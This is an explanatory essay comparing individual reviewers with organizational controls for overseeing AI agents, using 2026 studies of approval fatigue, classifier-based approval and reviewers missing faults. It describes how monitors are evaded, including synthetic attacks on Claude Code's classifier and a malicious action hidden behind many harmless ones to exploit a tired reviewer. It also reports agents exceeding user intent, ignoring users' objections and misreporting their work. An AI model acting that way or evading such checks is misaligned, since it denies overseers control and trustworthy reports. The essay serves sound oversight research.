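# Oversight of AI agents by organizations rather than by individual reviewers

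## AI agents at work and the two ways of overseeing them

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with software tools. It reads, writes and plans using a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, and its tools let it search a database, change a file, send an email or pay a bill. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork, and usually have one person approve or check what an agent does. Some researchers and regulators doubt that one person can keep up with the speed and volume of agents' work. They would have the organization take on more of the control by deciding who may assign which tasks to an agent, what the software lets the agent do, who checks whom, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

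People disagree about what counts as an "agent". The shortest definition is in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026): "A chatbot answers; an agent acts." The definition in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) is more useful for oversight because it specifies that the language model chooses the actions, their order and their number while the task is running. Two runs of the same task can therefore take different steps. A company can't read an agent's procedure before switching it on, as it can with the rules of its ordinary accounting software, because the procedure doesn't exist yet.

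### From a goal to a payment

A hypothetical manufacturer uses an agent in its accounts department to read 600 supplier invoices a day, match them to purchase orders and pay them. This kind of work is fairly ordinary. Deloitte, the consultancy, reports that agents it set up for a client read invoices, some of them handwritten, and pick out the vendor, currency and date.

The agent's goal might be a single sentence, such as "Pay every valid invoice by its due date." The model receives this goal, the text of an invoice and a list of tools, such as ones for looking up orders, reading supplier records and scheduling bank transfers. It drafts a plan and then writes a tool call, which is a structured request naming one tool and its inputs (for example, look up order 4471). The host program, rather than the model itself, runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next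 step. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing and adjusting until the task is finished or the agent needs a person.

The host program matters because other software, or a person, can still refuse the $8,000 payment after the model requests it and before it is made. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis on that interval. It argues that a company should decide whether to authorize each call, rather than issue the agent a broad credential at the start.

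A refusal at that point helps only if the mistake is visible there, and many mistakes happen earlier. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does. The user leaves the agent to decide how to do the task as well as to do it. In a computational biology laboratory that they studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The researchers discovered the error only when they went back through the steps.

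A payments agent could do something similar. An invoice arrives for 1,200 bearings against an order for 1,000. The agent finds an older order from the same supplier with 200 bearings outstanding and books the difference to that. The totals now agree and the agent pays the invoice, although the factory may no longer have wanted those 200 bearings.

The main practical difference between an agent and a chatbot is that an agent's wrong step has often taken effect by the time a person reads about it, if anyone ever does. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, so the reader can check it first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Errors also spread from one step to later ones. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance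 for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads to an excessive reorder at a later step.

It is less clear how often the damage is permanent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls by the company's customers' agents and classes only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. That is reassuring about agents in general, though Anthropic's own model did the classifying, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. The figure is less reassuring for an accounts department, because IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions and the manufacturer's agent makes 600 of them a day.

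### Before, during and after

Supervision can come before an action, while the agent is working, or once it has finished.

The strict form of prior approval is the human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Many writers, including Mitchell and colleagues, use the phrase more loosely for almost any human participation. The main merit of the strict form is that nothing happens by default. A payment, for example, does not go out until a clerk approves it. Waiting for approval also makes the process slow, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a person who must approve every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. As a compromise, Anthropic's coding product lets the user approve the whole plan up front and skip the prompts for each step. This reduces interruptions, but the steps the agent carries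 out can still depart from the approved plan.

Under monitoring, the agent proceeds unless somebody stops it. This is usually called "human on the loop", a term that *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, reserves for a supervisor who watches aggregate behaviour rather than approving each output. Users seem to move towards monitoring on their own as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not a loss of interest. That is plausible, but the interruption rates don't show whether users stepped in at the right moments.

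Review afterwards cannot prevent an error in the case under review, but the manufacturer may recover some money, and it can correct the books and change the settings for next time. Such review also takes more work than it might seem. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. If each of the manufacturer's invoices left a trail only a tenth as long, reading it at an ordinary pace would take about three minutes.

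Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that practitioners combined setting limits beforehand, watching the agent run and reading the results, in varying proportions. How closely they looked depended on the importance of the task and the consequences of the action, as it should, but also on time pressure and how far they trusted the agent. A company that lets reviewers decide how closely to look therefore gets less scrutiny on busy days, even though a reviewer's deadline has no bearing on whether a payment is sound.

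### Watching, permitting and answering

Much of the muddle about controlling agents comes from treating oversight, permission and accountability as one thing.

Oversight means watching what an agent does and intervening when necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its definition and adds that intervention requires an overseer who understands enough to see the problem and has the means to act on it. A clerk who can watch payments but has no way to stop them is therefore not overseeing them.

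A permission is a technically enforced limit on what the agent can read, change, spend or start, and it works whether or not anybody is watching. If the bank's system rejects transfers above $10,000 from the agent's account, the agent cannot make a larger one from that account, whatever the model's reasoning. A written instruction to stay under $10,000 is weaker, and IMDA advises companies to block access to a tool outright where they can rather than rely on prompts. The same guidance distinguishes the range of actions open to an agent from its autonomy, meaning how freely it decides among them. The manufacturer could give its agent wide freedom over how to match invoices but almost none over whom to pay.

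However, permissions define only what an agent can do. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to distinguish what an agent may do from what its user intended. The case of the bearings shows why, since the agent had every permission it needed to pay for them.

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and to bear the consequences. It falls largely on the deployer, the organization that puts an agent to work, rather than the company that built it. The deployer chooses the tools, sets the policies and issues the credentials. Having somebody approve the agent's actions does not shift the duty onto that person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loan-servicing agent whose reviewer went through three hundred proposals a day and approved the freezing of customers' accounts. On the book's reading of European and Indian data protection law, the organization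 is still accountable for those accounts, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. IMDA holds both the deploying organization and the people who oversee the agent accountable. How to divide the blame between them is a hard legal question, but a company can have extensive oversight on paper, give its agent loose permissions, and still be fully accountable for the result.

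### A clerk with a queue, or rules around the agent

Individual oversight means that one person approves, monitors or checks particular actions or outputs. In the accounts department, a clerk checks each invoice in a queue. At three minutes each, 600 invoices a day take 30 hours to check, which is the work of four full-time clerks.

The company could hire the four clerks. Their salaries may be cheaper than one large payment to a fraudster, and a clerk who has dealt with a supplier for ten years will notice things that no rule covers. But the agent would then save little, and Passi and Singh argue that agents in general lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action. If the company keeps only one clerk, on an eight-hour day, that clerk can spend 48 seconds on each invoice, or check 160 properly and approve the other 440 unchecked. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports an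 argument that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity. Even with the full three minutes per invoice, overseers can miss errors, as Gaube and colleagues note. Some human involvement is still common. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls in its sample had a human in the loop in some way.

Institutional oversight is supervision through an organization's rules, roles, permissions, checks and records, which do not depend on any one person's attention. For example, the finance director lets the agent pay an invoice on its own if it matches an open order, the supplier is already on the register and the amount is under $10,000. Invoices that fail any of these tests go to the clerk. The software does not let the agent add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details; the purchasing department does that. The system records each payment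 and the rule that allowed it, and an auditor who does not report to the finance director pulls a sample every month. If 30 of the 600 invoices fall outside the rules on a given day, the clerk can spend ten minutes on each and finish in five hours.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a closely related design. A purchasing agent places routine reorders by itself, but the system sends any multi-year exclusive contract above the agent's threshold to the procurement director, with the evidence on the supplier and the reason for escalating it. The system can lower the threshold if the agent's recent behaviour looks risky.

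People still write the rules, decide the exceptions and read the audit. The difference between the two arrangements shows when the clerk is tired or in a hurry. If the clerk's approval is the only safeguard, a bad payment goes out, but if the limits are built into the software and other people's jobs, the agent still cannot redirect a supplier's money to a new account. Those limits can still miss mistakes. The 200 unwanted bearings, and the next 200, could pass every one of the finance director's rules, though a sharp clerk might have caught them.

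The question is whether the main safeguard on an agent's actions should be the person reviewing each action or the organization around the agent. The main safeguard is the one the company relies on to stop an ordinary bad payment, and designs and funds accordingly. Choosing one doesn't rule out using the other. Mitchell and colleagues focus on the human overseer but assign many of their remedies to the deploying organization, including rotating reviewers, enforcing breaks, planting known errors to test attention, and keeping the job away from anyone who gains from an approval. The institutional design above still leaves a clerk to review 30 difficult invoices. The dispute is over whether the next hour of effort should go into closer reading or tighter limits, and the answer may well differ between a $40 bill for printer paper and a $400,000 machine.

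## How well individual reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

How much a company should rely on a person's approval depends on how many bad actions that person stops. In experiments from 2026, reviewers stopped between about one in seven and about three in five. Much of this variation probably comes from what the reviewers could see and how many decisions they had already made.

### One dangerous command in a session

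Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. In manual mode, it shows the user a permission prompt first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how people answer those prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

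The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through its "auto mode", which replaces the human approver with a classifier, here a second language model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

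Testers also did worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which reviewers scrutinize requests less as more of them come in. But fatigue explains only part of the poor result, since even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

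These numbers may be biased. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them quicker to click through prompts than a developer whose files are at risk. Knowing they were being watched may instead have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command after 50 prompts, or whether its timing was randomized, so the late group may have differed from the early one in other ways. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. Still, it would take a very large bias to produce the entire gap of 75 percentage points between the testers and the classifier.

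### How good the classifier is

The 89% applies to commands that were obviously dangerous. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results on harder cases. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent went further than its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak private data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

In most of the misses on real actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier has to guess whether the request covered something the user would know. Anthropic therefore called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment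 with the 1,053 testers suggests that few people do.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also tested the classifier by writing synthetic attacks designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

A more basic problem is that a reviewer may not be able to tell what a command does from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", a routine instruction to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so it can remove only temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. They ran auto mode on 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, and 62.7% ended in damage. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so they didn't measure Anthropic's standard product.

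Wu and colleagues first ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gave the approving model a short report of what had changed. Damage fell to 6.9% with the same agent and the same approving model. They didn't test people, but a person who reads only the text of the command has no more information than the approving model had without the report, so hiring more attentive reviewers wouldn't fix the problem.

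### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were harmless, and Anthropic expects most prompts to concern safe, routine commands. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence that they don't want to read them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance.

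Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, and because a model graded the sessions.

Field data on code review show a slower drift toward approval. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers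 weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the likeliest explanation, because reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but still inspect as closely. This argument isn't entirely convincing, since the agents were updated during the study, better code needs fewer comments, and the study didn't measure code quality directly. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, these reviewers approved only 42% of submissions. Code reviewers, who have a whole change to consider and a project to protect, behave very differently from users who just want to dismiss a prompt.

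In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including deletions, leaks and security flaws that nobody had yet exploited. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approvals.) Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the software was approving actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. A few reports fell into both groups. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains.

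In most of those 105 reports, nobody reviewed the action. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures and can't show how often users stopped an action in time. Still, they suggest that a company should check whether approval is switched on before it worries about how well people review actions.

### Checking without finding the fault

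Even a conscientious reviewer can miss a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each use a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault that passed them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

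Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager will therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

Few of the misses came from a lack of effort. In 65 of the 71 attempts, the participant did some checking beyond the automatic tests, but only 35 attempts produced evidence that could expose the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total charges, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. In five attempts, the participant had evidence of the fault on the screen but misread it.

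More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Success also varied by fault, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% success rate depends partly on which faults Dissanayake and colleagues chose.

Reviewers also miss agents' mistakes outside programming. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In another, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart held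 only two.

A reviewer who spots a problem may still be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents involving people and agents. In 60 of them, nobody could intervene in time, sometimes because the agent finished within seconds and sometimes because it never paused for approval. In another category of 42 incidents, someone recognized the problem and tried to stop the agent or hand the task to a person, but failed. Often the agent received the user's objection and carried on anyway.

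### Fewer prompts

If people tire of prompts, one way to send fewer is to let users decide some matters in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

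One group approved or refused every action. A second group ruled on only the 10 actions a model had picked out, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

The people who decided case by case blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while those who had written rules blocked 39.6%. The difference was still about 20 percentage points after adjustment. The group with the model's selection blocked 53.9%. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group late in the study, but the originally randomized participants showed much the same pattern.

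The rules failed mainly because most of them put off the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then tended to approve actions when the software asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 on the spot. They approved 67% of the overreach that reached them as prompts, compared with 40% for people who decided every action and 46% for those with the model's selection. The reason for the higher rate is unclear. Setting a policy may have made people feel that the screening had already happened, but Yan's experiment can't show that.

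Some participants were reluctant to rule out actions that their tasks didn't need. No task that day required private data, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for it and only 10 chose "never". When participants chose "never" for any kind of action, the software blocked all 31 cases of overreach that the rule covered, but it also blocked 11 actions that the tasks needed. The result is a reason to be cautious about rules that hand the decision back to the same person. It is less relevant to firm limits written by someone who knows the work better.

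The other approach is to let software choose which actions deserve a person's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this. A guard gives every action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

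where n is the number of prompts so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th prompt, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

If the guard escalates too little, it allows dangerous actions itself. If it escalates too much, it tires the reviewer, who then approves them. Suppose the reviewer is already tiring and five dangerous actions are still to come. One more prompt before them lowers the chance of catching each by two percentage points, so the reviewer catches 0.1 fewer of them on average. The extra prompt is worth sending only if it has a better than one in ten chance of leading to a catch itself. Most routine actions have a much lower chance, so safety is highest when the guard escalates fewer than all actions.

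| Prompts before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result does not justify setting a real system to 64%. Two-thirds of the 125 test actions needed approval or blocking, but such actions are presumably rare in ordinary work, where the best share would be much lower. Turan also acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The curve is optimistic in one respect, since it starts with a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers started at 17%.

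In the same model, an attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones gets it approved 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26%, the same trick fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. These results are also simulated, but they assume only that people tire.

A rougher calculation uses Anthropic's measured rates instead of an assumed curve. Suppose an agent produces 200 prompts in a session and 2 of them, at random positions, are dangerous. On average, 0.5 dangerous prompts fall among the first 50, where the reviewer catches 17%, and 1.5 fall among the remaining 150, where the reviewer catches 5%. The reviewer therefore catches an average of 0.5 × 0.17 + 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.16 dangerous prompts per session.

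Now suppose that a filter shows the reviewer only 20 prompts, and that these contain 80% of the dangerous ones, or 1.6 on average. The reviewer is still fresh and catches 17% of those, or 0.27 on average. That is 70% more than without the filter, from reading a tenth as many prompts, even though the filter misses a fifth of the dangerous ones. The reviewer would catch as many as without the filter if it picked out only 47% of the dangerous prompts.

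But on these figures, about 1.7 of the 2 dangerous actions still get through, because the person approved most of the dangerous actions the filter flagged. If the system blocked all 20 flagged actions, it would stop 1.6 dangerous ones instead of 0.27, but it would also hold up about 18 harmless ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a delay does. It may do almost none to a coding agent that can try another route.

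A reviewer might do better than 17% if the list were short and one item in 12 were dangerous, rather than long with one in 100. Yan's results are slight evidence against this, since people who saw 10 actions blocked no more overreach than people who saw all 18. But 18 decisions are probably too few to tire anybody.

### The case for the individual reviewer

The same studies contain some good evidence for human review. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission prompts. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it is written in ordinary language and easy to change. The high rejection rate clearly shows that users read the plans, though they may reject them for reasons of taste, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have done harm.

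Yan's case-by-case group is the best direct evidence that individual reviewers can distinguish good actions from bad. Its participants had no technical background, yet they refused about 60% of the overreach and only about 6% of the actions that the tasks required. Their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's professional testers, though the two tasks were very different. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of consequences ("Buy a $25 airport lounge pass") instead of shell commands, made only 18 decisions, and met something questionable more than a third of the time. These differences suggest that the poor results in the Anthropic study owe a good deal to the kind of question reviewers were asked.

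A defender of individual review can add that the user is often the only one who knows what the request meant, and that Anthropic's classifier went wrong in judging this. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Similarly, the manufacturer's accounts clerk would review the 30 or so payments a day that fall outside the rules, each with a sentence on what will happen to the money.

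### Losing the skill to oversee

All of these experiments tested people who could already do the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this ability shouldn't be taken for granted. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them.

The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. People keep a skill by practicing it, but once a machine does the routine work, its operator practices less and follows the details less closely. The operator still has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in rare and difficult cases. On this view, an accounts clerk who no longer matches invoices will gradually get worse at spotting suspicious ones.

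Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signs of user approval. A tired reviewer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on those approvals can favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are harder to review properly. The next version of the agent then gets even less scrutiny. This could happen without any developer intending it.

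The evidence that using agents erodes reviewers' skill, and so makes them catch fewer mistakes, is uneven. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation, studies of people writing with chatbots, and developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. In the experiment on silent faults, better programmers found more of the faults, so losing skill should mean catching fewer. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that using agents erodes skill, since Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with agents and success at finding faults. A single session with 36 people is a weak test of an effect that might take years, but if the damage were quick and large, some sign of it should have appeared.

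One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their reply is reasonable but omits that people can learn to review better when they find out what they missed, which seldom happens in ordinary work.

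### Remedies, tested and untested

The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend would supply that information. Anthropic's experiment was a planted-error test, and it shows that the method works for measuring attention. However, a company would need to plant quite a few errors, because a reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous items will miss ten planted ones in a row about 16% of the time. A handful of tests is therefore more informative about a whole department than about any one person.

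It is less certain whether planted errors make people more careful. In the silent-fault experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. The effect of a single visible failure may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly treat it as suggestive.

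Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface to help reviewers by showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a tidier account of the process may make it look more reasonable.

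Holding back an agent's changes until the end looks more promising. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this, so the user reviews one list of actual changes instead of many commands. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. The trial didn't measure how often real users would make the right choice. The method also can't help once a payment has left the bank or the agent has sent a password.

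Rotating reviewers has had no comparable test. Yu and colleagues suggest it for code review, along with a second look at long runs of approvals, but tested neither. The Anthropic figures indicate how much rotation could help. If four fresh people each took 50 of the 200 prompts in the earlier example, they would catch 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 dangerous actions on average, slightly more than one person with the filter. The company would be paying four people to read all 200 prompts between them, and they would still approve 83% of the dangerous actions.

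These studies also don't test role separation, in which nobody who gains from an approval does the review. In the Anthropic and Yan experiments, the person answering the prompts was also trying to complete the task, so every refusal made it harder to finish. It would be fairly easy to repeat either experiment with a reviewer who has no stake in the task, and this would show how much of the problem comes from inattention and how much from wanting to finish.

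## The argument for making the organization the unit of control

Because reviewers have performed poorly, some researchers have concluded that an organization shouldn't make a reviewer its main safeguard. One version of this argument, about governments, predates today's AI agents. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that give people a role in overseeing government software. The software mostly makes predictions, such as how likely a defendant is to be rearrested, and an official uses the prediction to make the decision. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 require human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

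Green's first criticism is that people can't do the job these policies give them. An official who clicks "approve" on everything satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London trusted the software too much, judging facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Policies that require "meaningful" input often rely on explaining the algorithm to the official, but in several studies explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

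Some evidence points the other way. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of the research also concerns one official reviewing one prediction, so it applies only roughly to an agent that takes dozens of steps.

The second criticism is that these policies make bad software look safe and shift the blame to frontline staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the police investigation, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would hold the chief accountable for choosing to use the system and the vendors for choosing to sell it. The investigators would share responsibility, but how much should depend on whether anyone could reasonably have done the checking expected of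 them. Better reviewers wouldn't answer this criticism, because they would make it easier to defend a system that Green thinks the police should never have bought.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency writes a report justifying its use of the algorithm. The report must explain why the use is acceptable, how much the decision depends on individual circumstances, and how reliable the algorithm is at this task. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can, by running experiments before launch with laypeople and then with its own staff. It must also plan for monitoring after launch. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's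 approval for surveillance technology.

### From a fly's legs to a company's duties

Passi and Singh start from the overseer's work. In another of the fruit-fly laboratory's tests, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, began with a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong.

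Ryo's check is quick and clever, but it can miss a common mistake. Numbering starts at zero in Python and at one in MATLAB, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible.

Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
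- **Observation:** the overseer can see and interpret the steps as well as the result.
- **Control:** the overseer can set limits on tools, data and actions.
- **Intervention:** the overseer can pause, redirect or undo the work in time.

Researchers have found that companies building agents concentrate on letting users intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button is of little use if users can't tell when the agent needs to be stopped.

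They therefore recommend that a company secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before it adopts an agent. It should define in advance what counts as an incident. It should give overseers time, training and authority, and specify who can halt the agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun or contest a result. Individual users, teams and the whole organization each need their own form of review.

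The fieldwork supports the four conditions better than it supports this program. The laboratory team was evaluating agents, and it examined their records after each run with more time and expertise than most offices have. Passi and Singh didn't compare companies that follow their advice with companies that don't.

Passi and Singh also mean something different from Green by "institutional" oversight. Green wants outsiders to oversee the institution, so he would give them a say in whether the manufacturer should have a payments agent at all. Passi and Singh mostly assume the company will use an agent and ask what it must provide so that its staff can supervise the agent. A company could follow all their recommendations and still use an agent for something Green would prohibit.

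Neither position is quite the same as relying on the finance director's $10,000 limit, which works when nobody is watching. Passi and Singh want limits too, but they still consider the user necessary. The case for making the organization the main safeguard therefore has to combine their work with Green's. It can be put in four steps:

1. At working volume, individual reviewers miss most serious errors.
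2. The organization determines what a reviewer can know, see and stop.
3. The organization can change those conditions, and others can make it bear the cost of failing to.
4. The main duty of control therefore belongs to the organization.

### Whether reviewers miss most errors

The manufacturer's agent handles 600 invoices a day, and one clerk can check 160 of them properly. If the clerk picks those 160 at random, they will miss most of the bad invoices, however skilled they are. A clerk who never misses a fault in an invoice they read will catch only 27% of the bad ones. If they spot 60% of the faults they see, about the rate of the best group in Yan's experiment, they will catch 16%.

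A good clerk would prioritize invoices rather than pick at random, opening those from new suppliers first and then those for suspiciously round sums. They might find most of the bad ones that way. If the finance director's rules send the clerk only 30 invoices a day, volume is no longer an obstacle. The general claim that reviewers miss most serious errors is therefore too strong.

This qualification weakens the argument only slightly. The finance director, not the clerk, set the load of 600 invoices by deciding how many clerks to employ and which invoices to send them. An organization that wants to rely on its reviewers has to arrange the work so that they can succeed, which already gives it a large part of the duty.

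### What the clerk can see

In the earlier example, the agent matched 200 surplus bearings to an old order and paid for them. To stop that payment, the clerk has to know that the agent sometimes matches invoices to older orders, see on the approval screen which order it used, and have the authority and time to reject the match before the bank sends the money. The company decides on the clerk's training and authority and the payment timetable, and usually has some say over the screen.

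The manufacturer doesn't decide everything. If the agent keeps no record of why it chose the older order, the manufacturer can't show the clerk the reason. Passi and Singh therefore divide the duty between builders and deployers. A large manufacturer might make such records a condition of purchase, but a firm with 40 employees will probably have to take what the vendor offers or do without the agent. The second step is convincing as a comparison of the organization with its clerk, but much less so as a comparison of the organization with the company that built the agent.

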